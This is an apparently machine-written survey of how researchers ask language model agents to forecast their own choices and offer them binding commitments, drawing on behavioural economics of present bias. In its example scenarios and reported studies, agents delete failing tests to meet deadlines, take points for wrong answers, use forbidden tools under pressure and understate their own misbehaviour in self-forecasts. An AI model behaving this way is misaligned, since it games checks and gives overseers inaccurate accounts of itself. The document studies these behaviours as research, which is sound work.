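# Self-prediction and commitment choices in language model agents

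## Self-forecasts, changed plans and binding options

In work on language model agents, self-prediction means asking a model what it will choose before the choice arrives, then checking the answer against what it does. In a commitment choice, the agent decides at that same early point whether to restrict its later options or leave them open. Together, the two tests help show whether the agent knows what it will do and whether it acts on that knowledge. Most of the vocabulary comes from economists who study self-control in people, but AI developers have begun to care about self-prediction too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, lists accurate self-prediction among its safe behaviours.

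### The agent, and why its runs differ

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. What the network learned in training is stored in its weights, a large fixed set of numbers. Its input text at any moment is called its context. To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that carries out actions the model requests, such as running a command or opening a file, and returns the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as the combination of a model and a scaffold. At each step, the model receives a context and writes a response, the environment returns a result, and the whole exchange becomes the context for the next step.

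An agent run twice on the same task will often do different things. This is partly deliberate, because the program that picks tokens usually draws at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far it strays from the likeliest token. At temperature zero it always takes the likeliest token, but in practice the output still doesn't repeat exactly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions. Other users' traffic can therefore change which token the program picks when two are almost equally likely.

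Small differences between runs often grow into large ones. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on 500 software problems, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of tokens and ended in different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. For about a third of the problems, then, "will you solve this?" can only be answered with a frequency. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, ran each configuration once per bug in its main experiment, so chance could determine whether a bug counted as fixed. The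 researchers repeated part of the experiment to see how much that mattered.

The noise ceiling is the best score any forecaster can achieve when an agent's choices vary between runs. If an agent takes one option in seven runs out of ten, a forecaster who must name a single choice does best by naming that option every time, and will be right 70% of the time.

### Who the later self is

Economists often treat a person who plans over time as a series of selves. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes today's self as deciding what to do today and then handing control to tomorrow's self, for whom "now" is a different day. This is a metaphor for people but close to a literal description of a language model agent. The agent's "future self", as the term is used here, is only the same weights in a later context, and nothing from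 the earlier conversation carries over unless the scaffold has saved it. Anthropic tells Claude that it can lack persistent memory and can run as several instances at once. The lack of memory is useful to experimenters because in a separate-session test, where the forecast and the choice happen in different conversations, the model cannot read its own forecast and simply follow it.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, start from the view that a language model has no natural, unique boundary around "I". The word might refer to the weights, the running process, the model family, a goal or a set of preferences. They trained five open-weight models on plain statements of one of these views, with no mention of wants or intentions, and then told each model that an identical deployment existed elsewhere. Before the training, the models identified that deployment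 as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. After it, models trained on "you are your weights" did so in 70% of answers, and models trained on "you are this running process" never did.

The copy in that scenario runs alongside the model rather than after it, so the numbers don't apply directly to later sessions. They do suggest some care with binding offers, because a model invited to restrict "yourself" tomorrow may treat the restricted session as someone else. This is less of a problem for forecasts, because the log records what the weights did regardless of what the model meant by "I".

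### Binding options, and two senses of "commitment"

The standard illustration is Odysseus, whose ship is nearing the island of the Sirens. Their song draws sailors to their deaths, and he expects that he will steer for the shore once he hears it. If he says so in advance, he is making a self-forecast, which is a statement of what one will choose or how often one will choose it. He could take the flexible option and sail on untied, which leaves all his later choices open. Or he could take a binding option and have the crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders, which removes some of his later choices. Milder binding options only penalise some later choices. The realised choice is what he does when he hears the song. For a language model, the realised choice is taken from the logs, never from the model's own account.

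When an agent takes a binding option, an experimenter can't observe what it would have done without it. The experimenter can therefore score the agent's self-forecast only when the agent stayed free to choose. In the other cases, the experimenter can still measure commitment demand, which is how often the agent takes the binding option or what price it will pay for it.

Recent work on language models also uses "commitment" to mean the point at which a model's preference stops changing. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model move through a small grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a direction immediately. The point after which its preferred direction no longer changed, which they call "action commitment", came at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.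 In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something similar on simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. The model's preference settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer became readable.

Both results concern when a single decision settles. This report instead uses "commitment" in the economists' sense, which *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) defines as the removal of some future choices. The grid result still matters for forecasting. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction eventually taken had a probability of only 0.35, with four directions to choose from, and the preference switched six times on average before it settled. If that holds beyond one small model in one small grid, a forecast made before the reasoning starts is about a decision the model has not yet made.

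### How a plan comes apart

An agent is time-inconsistent if it plans one choice in advance and makes another when the moment comes, without having learned anything new. (For an agent whose runs vary, one mismatch proves little; the frequencies have to shift.) The usual model of this is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, credit it to Phelps and Pollak, who devised it in 1968 to describe how generations care about one another. David Laibson later applied it to a single person's self-control. A reward available now counts in full, and a reward t periods away is multiplied by β × δ^t:

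value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the reward now, u₁ the reward one period from now, and so on. The parameter δ represents ordinary impatience. On its own, it never makes the agent change its plan, because delaying a reward from time 1 to time 2 multiplies its value by δ whether the agent evaluates the delay at time 0 or at time 1. The parameter β, when it is below 1, adds a preference for immediate rewards. At time 0 the agent still discounts the delay from time 1 to time 2 by a factor of δ, but at time 1 it discounts the same delay by βδ.

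A later paper, *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015), uses a quick calculation to show why the second parameter is needed. Someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow, and who discounts at a steady rate, would weight a year from now at 0.99^365, or about 0.026. That person would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year, which nobody does.

This example uses numbers from the teaching notes *Sophisticated present bias*. An agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 chooses between a reward of 10 at time 1 and a reward of 16 at time 2. At time 0 both rewards are in the future, so the agent values them at 5 and 8 and plans to wait for the 16. At time 1 the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 16 still counts for 8, so the agent takes the 10.

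Whether the agent foresees this change of plan depends on a third number, β̂ ("beta-hat"), the β it believes it will have later. O'Donoghue and Rabin call an agent sophisticated if β̂ equals β, naive if β is below 1 but β̂ equals 1, and partially naive if β̂ lies between β and 1. At time 0 the agent predicts that its later self will value waiting at 16 × β̂ and compare that with 10. It foresees the change only if β̂ is below 10/16, or 0.625.

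| Agent (β = 0.5) | β̂ | Predicted value of waiting, at time 1 | Self-forecast | Realised choice if free | Most it would pay at time 0 to bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | 8 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | 3 |
| Partially naive | 0.6 | 9.6 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | 3 |
| Partially naive | 0.8 | 12.8 | waits | takes the 10 | 0 |
| Naive | 1 | 16 | waits | takes the 10 | 0 |

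The last column follows from the forecast. An agent that expects to take the 10 values its freedom to choose at 5 and a binding commitment to the 16 at 8, so it should give up as much as 3 to bind itself. An agent that expects to wait anyway sees no gain from binding itself. The agent in the second row underestimates its own bias but still forecasts correctly, so one correct forecast is weak evidence of exact self-knowledge. If the later reward is raised to 18, the same agent wrongly forecasts that it will wait. It predicts that it will value waiting at 10.8, but at time 1 it actually values waiting at 9, less than the 10 it could take immediately.

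Self-knowledge can even hurt an agent that has no way to bind itself. The teaching notes add a reward of 6 at time 0. The naive agent turns it down, planning to take the 16, and ends up with 10. The sophisticated agent knows that it would only get the 10, which is worth 5 to it now, so it takes the 6. If it could bind itself, it would choose the 16. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. In tasks where agents collect rewards (with δ at 1), a naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one can end up with an exponentially small share of it. When the task is to minimize costs, the ranking reverses, and the naive agent can do exponentially badly.

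None of this implies that a language model has a β below 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin stress in their 2015 paper that present bias concerns when satisfaction arrives, not when money does, so cash payments are a poor test of it even in people. For a model reading about rewards in a prompt, it is far from clear what would count as immediate satisfaction. The formula is useful here for its logic. The section "How agents keep plans, promises and contracts" covers the evidence on whether models do change their plans.

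### Good reasons to stay free

An agent may decline to bind itself because it expects to learn something, rather than because it failed to foresee something. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and one item from it later. He showed that someone who never prefers a set to a larger one that contains it, and who may prefer two sets combined to either alone, behaves as if uncertain about their future tastes.

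Suppose the later reward in the example has a probability p of turning out to be worthless, and the agent will learn at time 1 whether it is. An agent with no present bias should now refuse the ropes at any price, because staying free lets it wait if the later reward is still good and take the 10 if it isn't. If the sophisticated agent with β at 0.5 stays free, it will take the 10 in every case, which is worth 5 at time 0. If it binds itself to wait, its expected value at time 0 is 8 × (1 − p). It should therefore bind itself if p is below 0.375 and stay free if p is above that.

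Amador and colleagues worked out this trade-off for saving, where people are tempted to spend but also expect to learn privately how much they will need. The stronger the temptation relative to the spread of possible needs, the less freedom a person should keep. The best arrangement always sets the same amounts of spending and saving for everyone whose need exceeds a certain level. Often it is a minimum-savings rule that leaves people free to save more.

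Language models add a complication because their choices can vary even when they have learned nothing new. An agent with no present bias might pick the option worth 16 in seven of ten runs and, purely because of sampling, the option worth 10 in the other three. Leaving the choice open is then worth 14.2 on average, while binding itself to the better option is worth 16. The agent has a sound reason to give up some payoff to bind itself, even though it is not time-inconsistent.

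A choice between binding and flexibility is informative, but interpreting it also requires the agent's forecast of its own behaviour. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that people who know they face temptation will want to bind themselves, those who know their future is uncertain will want flexibility, and those who recognise neither will pay for neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2015 paper describes a case that doesn't fit this pattern. Some shoppers keep buying snacks in small packets when large ones are cheaper, which looks like self-control but could equally be because they wrongly predict each time that they won't want many.

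An experimenter can ask a language model to predict its choice, then compare the prediction with the choice it makes. A correct prediction doesn't establish how the model arrived at it, since another model might have guessed the same from the same description. That other model's guess, called a cross-prediction, serves as the baseline. Only an agent that beats this baseline gives any sign of privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. An agent could have that information, correctly forecast that it will change its plan, and still not take an option that would bind it to the original plan.

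## Asking an agent to forecast its own choice

Suppose a coding agent will have to finish a program before a deadline, and one of the program's tests still fails. The agent can repair the code or delete the test. To get a self-forecast, an experimenter describes this situation to the model, asks what it will do, and requests the answer in a fixed form, such as one word or a percentage. The wording of the description and the question can change the forecast and sometimes the later choice.

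### Five ways to put the question

The narrowest format asks about a property of the model's answer to a given prompt:

> Here is a request: "Explain why this test fails." Don't answer it. What would the third word of your answer be? Reply with that word only.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, ask models to predict one of the first ten words of a reply. The models may not reason in writing, because they could then write out the whole reply and read off the word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to hypothetical questions by Laine and colleagues and to training experiments by Binder and colleagues. (The section "Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can" covers the training.) It is usually clear whether such a forecast was right, but choosing the third word of a reply isn't much of a decision.

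Asking for a single choice is closer to what most people mean by a forecast:

> You will be working on a program with one failing test and ten minutes left. Will you repair the code or delete the test? Reply REPAIR or DELETE.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) asks a model to forecast its own choices in the Trust Game. A player with $10 decides how much to send to a second player, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to return. The model forecasts what it will send in each of six rounds, with a brief explanation, and then plays. It does both in the role of an invented person with a given age, job and personality, so it is predicting what it will do in character.

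An experimenter can also ask for a probability for each option:

> You will be working on a program with one failing test and ten minutes left. How likely are you to fix the code, to delete the test, or to stop and ask the user? Give three percentages that add up to 100.

Naphade and colleagues give the model ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and prompt it to predict its eventual choice. They average ten runs to get a probability for each action. The target comes from another ten runs, in which the model reasons and then decides. Asking for a single choice many times and counting the answers can be misleading. A model that expects to delete the test 40% of the time may reply REPAIR in every run, because that is its best guess.

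A rate over many runs is the most natural question for an agent whose behaviour varies:

> Imagine 200 separate sessions that all begin with exactly this situation. In how many would you delete the test? Reply with a whole number.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ask models to forecast their own behaviour as rates out of 100 across nine tests. In one test, a user disputes a correct answer, and the rate is how often the model gives in. The hundred cases are different situations of one kind, such as questions from one academic subject, rather than repeats of one situation. An agent that always deletes the test in 30% of programs and never in the others has the same overall rate as an agent that deletes it at random 30% of the time in every program, so the prompt has to make clear whether the forecast is for a range of situations or for repeats of one.

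The last format is an intention questionnaire about one behaviour:

> How far do you agree, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)? "When a test still fails close to a deadline, I intend to leave the test in place."

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) bases its version on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which the most direct cause of an action is the person's intention to do that specific thing. Each item therefore names the action, its target, the context and the time, whereas an ordinary personality questionnaire would ask whether the respondent is cautious in general. However, a 6 on the scale doesn't correspond to any number of deleted tests, so an experimenter can only check whether higher answers go with more of the behaviour. That requires many pairs of answers and choices. Kocielnik and colleagues get about 54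 pairs for each model and task by varying the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt.

### Why one best guess can mislead

The clearest evidence against relying on single-choice forecasts comes from a study of people. In *Beliefs about Choice Reversals* (Coutts and Toussaert, 2025), participants choose how many screens of a tedious slider-dragging task to do in a week's time, from 10 to 100 in steps of ten, for a fixed payment at each level. A week later they choose again, this time for work they must do immediately. In the first session they also forecast that later choice, once as a single number and once as a chance for each of the ten amounts.

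Coutts and Toussaert describe a person who names the outcome they think most likely but gives it only a 40% chance. The other 60% covers outcomes in which they do less work. If they end up doing less, a researcher who has only the single number will think they failed to foresee the change and call them naive, even though they thought it more likely than not.

For this to happen, the 60% has to be spread over several amounts. Say the person plans 50 screens and holds these beliefs:

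| Screens | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 15% | 20% | 25% | 40% |

The most likely amount is 50, the median is 40 and the average is 39. All three are reasonable answers to "how many screens do you predict you will choose?", but only 50 makes the person look naive. Coutts and Toussaert don't specify which one to report, and check afterwards which one the answers match. In their pilot, the single number matched the person's most likely amount in 88% of cases, the median in 81% and the rounded average in 74%. These percentages overlap because the three amounts are often the same.

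The pilot has complete data for only 58 people. When asked for a single number, 86% predicted that they would stick to their plan, and 59% did. The probabilities the same people gave suggest less naivety than this gap does. Only 24% were certain of one amount, 28% gave their own single prediction less than an even chance, and the share of changed plans implied by the probabilities was close to the actual share. Some people were still naive, since half of the roughly sixteen who did less than planned had given no chance to the amount they chose. Coutts and Toussaert plan to include 1,000 people in the full study, but their registry entry, last updated in September 2025, lists no results yet.

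Coutts and Toussaert's way of collecting probabilities would be easy to copy with a language model. People first mark every amount they think possible and then divide the chances among those amounts, which makes it harder to forget an option. Each person makes the later decision only once, so Coutts and Toussaert can check the probabilities only across the group, for example by testing whether about 30% of those who gave an option a 30% chance went on to take it. A model can face the same decision hundreds of times, so the experimenter can compare the probability it gave an option with how often it takes that option, as the section "Scoring forecasts against what the agent does" explains. A forecast that names only a single choice doesn't allow this comparison.

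### Choices in the design

Kocielnik and colleagues run their questionnaire both in the same conversation as the task and in a separate session with the same settings. When the model's answers match its behavior within one conversation, it may only be acting in line with what it said earlier. A match across sessions requires a tendency present in both, and the section "Whether self-reported tendencies match later choices" covers how often one appears.

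**Full or summarised description.** A model forecasting in a separate session knows only what the prompt contains about the later situation. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation between forecast and measured rates of 0.04 when the prompt gave a general description and 0.24 when it gave the exact test questions (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). In a check on six smaller models, explaining how the researchers measured the behaviour, without showing the questions, did not help. Mannekote and colleagues likewise found no gain from including the game's rules when they asked models how personal traits affect trust.

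In long tasks, nobody can show the agent the full situation it will face later, because its own steps will help create it. Blandfort and Pawar could show only the opening of such tasks. A summary can describe the rest, but the model may misread it. For example, Mannekote and colleagues describe the second player in a game by a rule, such as returning at most $1. In one of their sample forecasts, the model justifies its first-round move by how the second player responded to each earlier transfer, although there had been none.

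**Reasoning on or off.** A forecaster that is allowed to reason and can see the full situation can do a dry run by working through the decision and reporting the result. This is a weaker forecast than it seems. If an agent repairs the code in seven runs out of ten, the noise ceiling is 70%, which a forecaster reaches by always predicting "repair". A dry run predicts "repair" only 70% of the time, so it matches the real run in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

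Naphade and colleagues let the model reason when choosing but not when forecasting, so that it can't forecast by working through the dilemma first. To check whether a forecast is more than the model's instant opinion, they also have it answer each dilemma directly, without reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than these direct answers were, so the model may have had some information about where its reasoning would lead. But the forecasting prompt may instead have made it read the dilemmas more carefully, which could bring its answers closer to the reasoned choices without any self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a smaller model suggests this possibility. The forecasting prompt made that model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and they conjecture that this produced a more careful reading.

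Reasoning also changes what the agent does and which questions it will answer. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused one question about its own record with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on. They treat the same model at two reasoning settings as two subjects, which is a sensible rule for any forecasting test.

**Forecast horizon.** In the human study the horizon is seven days, during which people's circumstances and moods can change. A week between sessions doesn't change a model unless someone updates its weights or scaffold. An agent's horizon is better measured by the number of steps between what the forecaster can see and the choice. Mannekote and colleagues asked the model to predict its behaviour one to six rounds ahead, and errors mostly grew with distance. They fixed the second player's behaviour by a rule so that the model had to predict only its own.

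**"You" or "a model like you".** Asking about AI agents in general instead of "you" provides a control for self-forecasts, because a model can answer correctly without knowing anything about itself. The change also affects how models understand the question. Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question. Six smaller models answered exactly zero 72% of the time when asked about themselves, and 49% of the time when asked about AI agents in general. Judging by the answers that changed most, models tend to answer "would you?" with a statement of policy ("I would not") and the general question with an estimate of how often something happens. An experimenter who wants a frequency should probably ask for one explicitly.

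**Rewards for accuracy.** Economists often pay people for good forecasts so that they take the question seriously. But people control the event they are forecasting, so someone could collect the payment by doing whatever they predicted. Coutts and Toussaert pay nothing for the single number, because earlier studies found that payment made no difference to it. For the probabilities they pay £0.20, which is small compared with the £3.30 a person earns for 40 screens, and they show the details of the payment rule only to people who click a button. It is unclear whether a promised reward motivates a language model. If an experimenter does mention one, it should appear only in the forecasting session, so that it can't give the agent a reason to make its forecast come true.

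### When the forecast causes the choice

A forecast left in the context becomes part of the input to the choice. If the agent has already written "I will repair the code", repairing the code is a natural continuation, and the forecast may come true for that reason alone. Kocielnik and colleagues saw this kind of effect even though their prompts never asked for consistency. Models that had answered questions about a behavior, such as avoiding losses in a card game, tended to adopt it.

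Mannekote and colleagues tested the effect directly, using models' beliefs about which sorts of people send more money. They first measured how well each model's beliefs matched the way its characters then played, and then repeated the game with those beliefs pasted into the prompt. The rank correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to about zero in Gemma 2 27B. They also pasted in altered beliefs. These correlated with the characters' behaviour at 0.40 at best, so the models did not just follow any belief in the prompt. The figures are coarse because each ranking has only two to six entries, but they show that stating a belief in the prompt can produce the consistency an experimenter was looking for.

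The basic control is a group that makes the choice without being asked to forecast it. Coutts and Toussaert assign 700 people to make forecasts and 300 to make only the work decisions. If forecasting makes people want to be consistent, the 300 should change their plans more often than the 700. With groups of this size, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a nine-percentage-point difference in how often people cut back their work, from a baseline of 30%.

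This control costs almost nothing with a language model, because every choice in a separate-session test is already a choice by an agent that nobody asked, as long as the scaffold saves no notes. An experimenter can then add other groups to find out what causes any difference:

| Group | What the agent sees before it chooses | What a difference from the first group would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | The task | (baseline) |
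| Question only | The question, with its answer deleted, then the task | The question itself shifts the choice |
| Own forecast | The question, its own answer, then the task | The question, the answer or both shift the choice |
| Planted forecast | The question, an answer the experimenter wrote, then the task | If choices follow the planted answer, forecasts can cause matching choices |

The experimenter should plant each possible answer equally often. Otherwise an agent that was going to repair the code anyway will seem to follow the planted answer "repair".

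### When the question gives away the approved answer

The question "Would you delete a failing test to meet a deadline?" hints at the right reply, so a model may say what a good agent should do rather than what it would do. Asking in a separate session doesn't prevent this, because the hint affects the forecast itself.

One of Blandfort and Pawar's tests is an exam that shows the points for each option and gives the most points to an option the model believes is wrong. When asked about this in general terms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast was that it would take the points 75% of the time. When the prompt spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its forecast dropped to zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecast fell from 44% to 8%. The extra detail mainly made the behaviour sound worse, although it should have helped the models forecast.

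A useful control is to ask the same question about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means bad behaviour, models' forecasts for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower than their forecasts for agents in general. On a test of factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were 7 points higher. Self-flattery can explain both results, while a tendency to give low numbers can explain only the first. However, asking about agents in general does not reveal the true rate. In a test of whether agents use forbidden tools under pressure, forecasts about "you" were 42 points too low on average, and forecasts about agents in general were 35 points too low.

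Asking a model to be honest seems to do little to improve its forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar added a line asking for the model's actual behaviour rather than what the asker might want to hear. Even choosing with hindsight whether to include the line for each model and test would have raised the average correlation between forecasts and behaviour by only 0.07. They also tried a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them. Researchers compare the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item to estimate how common it is, so nobody has to admit to it. The forecasts produced this way had no relation to behaviour.

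It helped more to show the model two situations and ask in which it would be more likely to misbehave. The model then doesn't have to state an incriminating number, and the correlation with measured behaviour was 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the direct question. However, the answers only rank the situations, so they give no rate to compare with the log.

Neutral wording is also worth trying, but it can fail in a different way. Blandfort and Pawar asked models whether they would change a correct answer after a user disagreed. The question didn't sound like an accusation, and many answers were graded rather than zero. But some models rated themselves firmest on the subjects where they gave in most.

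## Offering a choice between binding and staying flexible

Offering a model the chance to bind itself to a choice can show what it expects of itself without asking it for a number. Economists have made such offers to people many times, and their results are a reason for caution, because people accept or refuse for reasons that have little to do with how well they predict their own behavior.

### The steps of the test

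Suppose a coding agent will later have to choose between finishing a program and handing over a rough patch. The experimenter describes that decision in advance, including what each result is worth and what might change in the meantime, and asks for a self-forecast. Then comes the offer:

> In a later session you will either finish the program or hand over a patch. A: remove the patch option now. B: keep both options. Reply A or B.

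If the agent picks A, the scaffold withholds the command that submits a patch. If it picks B, both commands stay available. In some versions, the agent has to give up points to pick A, or to pick B. The experimenter records the answer, starts the later session and checks the log to see what the agent actually chose.

If every agent gets the option it chose, the test can't show what those that chose to be bound would have done if free. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, avoided this problem by granting people's requests only some of the time. Her 120 participants watched a number that changed every second and earned $2 each time they typed it correctly when prompted. The temptation was a strange personal story by someone in the room, which they could read during the task if they gave up the pay for one of the five prompts. Beforehand, they ranked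 three arrangements: no access to the story, a guarantee of reading it, or the freedom to decide during the task. Each person then had a 50% chance of getting that freedom regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, a weighted draw picked one of the three, with a 50%, 30% or 20% chance for their first, second or third choice. Because ranking an arrangement higher made it more likely, participants still had a reason to answer honestly. In the end, 87 of them were free to decide during the task, including many who had asked not to be.

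The same arrangement works for a model. The experimenter tells it that its answer will count with some probability, such as 50%, and then observes free choices both by agents that asked to be bound and by agents that didn't. If the later session contains no trace of the offer, both groups start from identical prompts, and any difference between them is due to chance. The random draw matters more when comparing several models, because the models that decline may be the ones that least need binding, and observing only those would understate how often models hand over the patch.

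### What binding is worth

Suppose finishing is worth 10 points and the patch is worth 4. With probability s, something makes finishing worthless before the later session, such as the user changing the specification, and the agent then hands over the patch if it can. When nothing has changed, the agent still hands over the patch with probability q. A good self-forecast is an accurate estimate of q.

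A bound agent earns 10 unless finishing has become worthless:

value if bound = 10(1 − s)

A free agent earns 4 when finishing has become worthless. Otherwise it earns 4 with probability q and 10 with probability 1 − q:

value if free = 4s + (1 − s)(10 − 6q)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of binding:

6q(1 − s) − 4s

The first term is the 6 points binding saves whenever it prevents a needless patch, and the second is the 4 points it loses whenever the patch would have been the right choice.

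When s is 0.1, an agent that forecasts a q of 0.05 expects 9 points if bound and 9.13 if free, so it declines to bind itself. That is the better choice if its forecast is right. If its true q is 0.4, it will average only 7.24 points, 1.76 fewer than if it had bound itself. The two options have equal expected value at a q of about 0.074, so an agent that hands over a needless patch more than 7.4% of the time should bind itself.

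An agent may also decline to bind itself when it knows exactly what it will do. At an s of 0.5, binding lowers even the average score of the agent with a q of 0.4 by 0.8 points, and the break-even q rises to two thirds. An agent can also benefit from binding without knowing its own q. If it accepts every binding offer because commitment sounds responsible, it gains an average of 1.76 points at an s of 0.1 and a q of 0.4.

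### Prices

From a yes or no, the experimenter learns only which side of 7.4% the agent's forecast seems to fall on. A price list gives a closer estimate by offering a series of choices, such as "bind and pay 0.5 points, or stay free" and "bind and pay 1 point, or stay free". The experimenter draws one row at random and carries out whatever the agent chose in that row. The agent's answers can't change the price in the row, so it has no reason to bargain. The price at which it switches from binding to staying free is what binding is worth to it. If s is 0.1, an agent that pays up to 1 point to bind is acting on a forecast q of (1 + 0.4)/5.4, or about 0.26. The list also needs rows in which staying free costs something, since the agent with a forecast of 0.05 should pay up to 0.13 points to stay free.

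Toussaert used eight rows, with amounts ranging from 1 to 50 cents for some people and from 1 to 10 extra minutes of the dull task for others. Whether the amounts were in money or time made no significant difference. Converting a language model's answers into a forecast assumes that the model chooses as if the points mattered in the way described.

Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, avoided that assumption by varying the probability of payment. He recruited 171 people online who could earn $0.40 a day for ten days by remembering to log in to a website. In each of 21 rows, they chose between relying on their memory and receiving the day's money with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Someone who takes the 70% chance but would rather rely on their memory than take a 65% chance expects to remember between 65% and 70%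 of the time. This holds however much they value $0.40, as long as they want it. For the coding agent, the equivalent is a lottery that makes it finish with a stated probability and hand over the patch otherwise. Leaving aside the chance that finishing becomes worthless, an agent with a q of 0.4 should accept any lottery that makes it finish more than 60% of the time.

People's choices implied that they expected to log in on 82% to 86% of days, but they logged in on 58%. Le Yaouanq classifies 56% of them as naive, 29% as sophisticated and 15% as pessimistic. Of the 50 sophisticated people, 49 logged in either every day or never, which made their behavior easy to forecast. With only ten days of data per person, individual statistical tests could confirm overconfidence for only 35% of participants and excess pessimism for one. An experimenter studying a model can run more sessions to get a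 larger sample.

One weakness of price lists is that some people switch back and forth between options. Le Yaouanq dropped five such people, and Toussaert allowed only one switch. With a model, it makes more sense to put each row in its own session and keep the inconsistent answers, because they measure how noisy its choices are.

### Forecast, offer and realised choice together

In the table, "low" and "high" mean below and above the break-even q, which is 7.4% when s is 0.1. The realised rate comes from free sessions where finishing was still worth 10.

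| Forecast q | Binding offer | Realised q | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Declines | Low | The forecast was right and the choice fits it. An agent that declines everything would look the same. |
| Low | Declines | High | Naivety. The agent didn't foresee the patches, so it saw no use for binding. |
| Low | Binds | Low | Binding appeals for some other reason, such as avoiding temptation or sounding responsible. |
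| Low | Binds | High | Binding helped, but the stated forecast doesn't explain it. The forecast may be flattering, or the agent may bind out of habit. |
| High | Binds | High | Sophistication. The agent foresaw the patches and acted on it. |
| High | Binds | Low | Pessimism, or caution about a temptation that the agent in fact resists. |
| High | Declines | High | The agent knows what it will do but doesn't act on it. It may not connect the two questions, or may not mind handing over a patch. |
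| High | Declines | Low | The choice fits the behaviour better than the forecast does, so the stated forecast may not be what guides the agent. |

Even a result in the sophisticated row is weak evidence when it comes from a single run, because an agent that answers at random will sometimes land there. Pessimism is even harder to establish. Le Yaouanq proves that a hidden cost of resisting temptation can explain nearly every case in which someone binds more than their later behaviour warrants, though it cannot explain binding less. His own task involved only forgetting, not temptation. An agent with good reason to want flexibility can also be mistaken for a naive one.

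### Why people decline

When people are offered a way to bind themselves, usually only a minority accept. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture notes, lists about twenty studies in which the binding option removed later choices. Take-up ranged from under 10% to 93% and averaged 45%. Even a small price can nearly eliminate take-up. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which 59% of people bound themselves when it was free and almost nobody did when it cost $0.25.

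Laibson, in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, argues that we should expect roughly this, even from people who know their own weaknesses. His model concerns a chore that takes an hour. The effort costs $20 on average but varies from day to day, and each day of delay costs another $5. The person's present bias, the β of the first section, is 0.7. If the effort can cost anything from $0 to $40, someone who commits to doing the chore on the first day pays $20 on average. Someone who stays free can wait for a day when the effort costs less, and pays about $16 in effort and delay even with some procrastination. A person with no present bias would pay $15. The bias therefore adds at most about $1, while committing would add about $4 compared with staying free. Laibson finds other values at which committing is worthwhile, but a $5 charge for setting up the commitment eliminates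 most of them, and partial naivety eliminates more.

People will pay for the freedom to respond to events. Dean describes an experiment he ran with McNeill, in which 124 people chose between contracts for doing sums. One contract paid only for reaching a low target, another only for a high target, and a third for either. About 35% preferred to keep both targets open, while 6% preferred to rule one out. Those who valued having the low target available as well as the high one used the low target 37% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Checking whether people use the options they value is worth copying in tests of agents, because an agent that gives something up to keep an option it never uses has probably misjudged itself.

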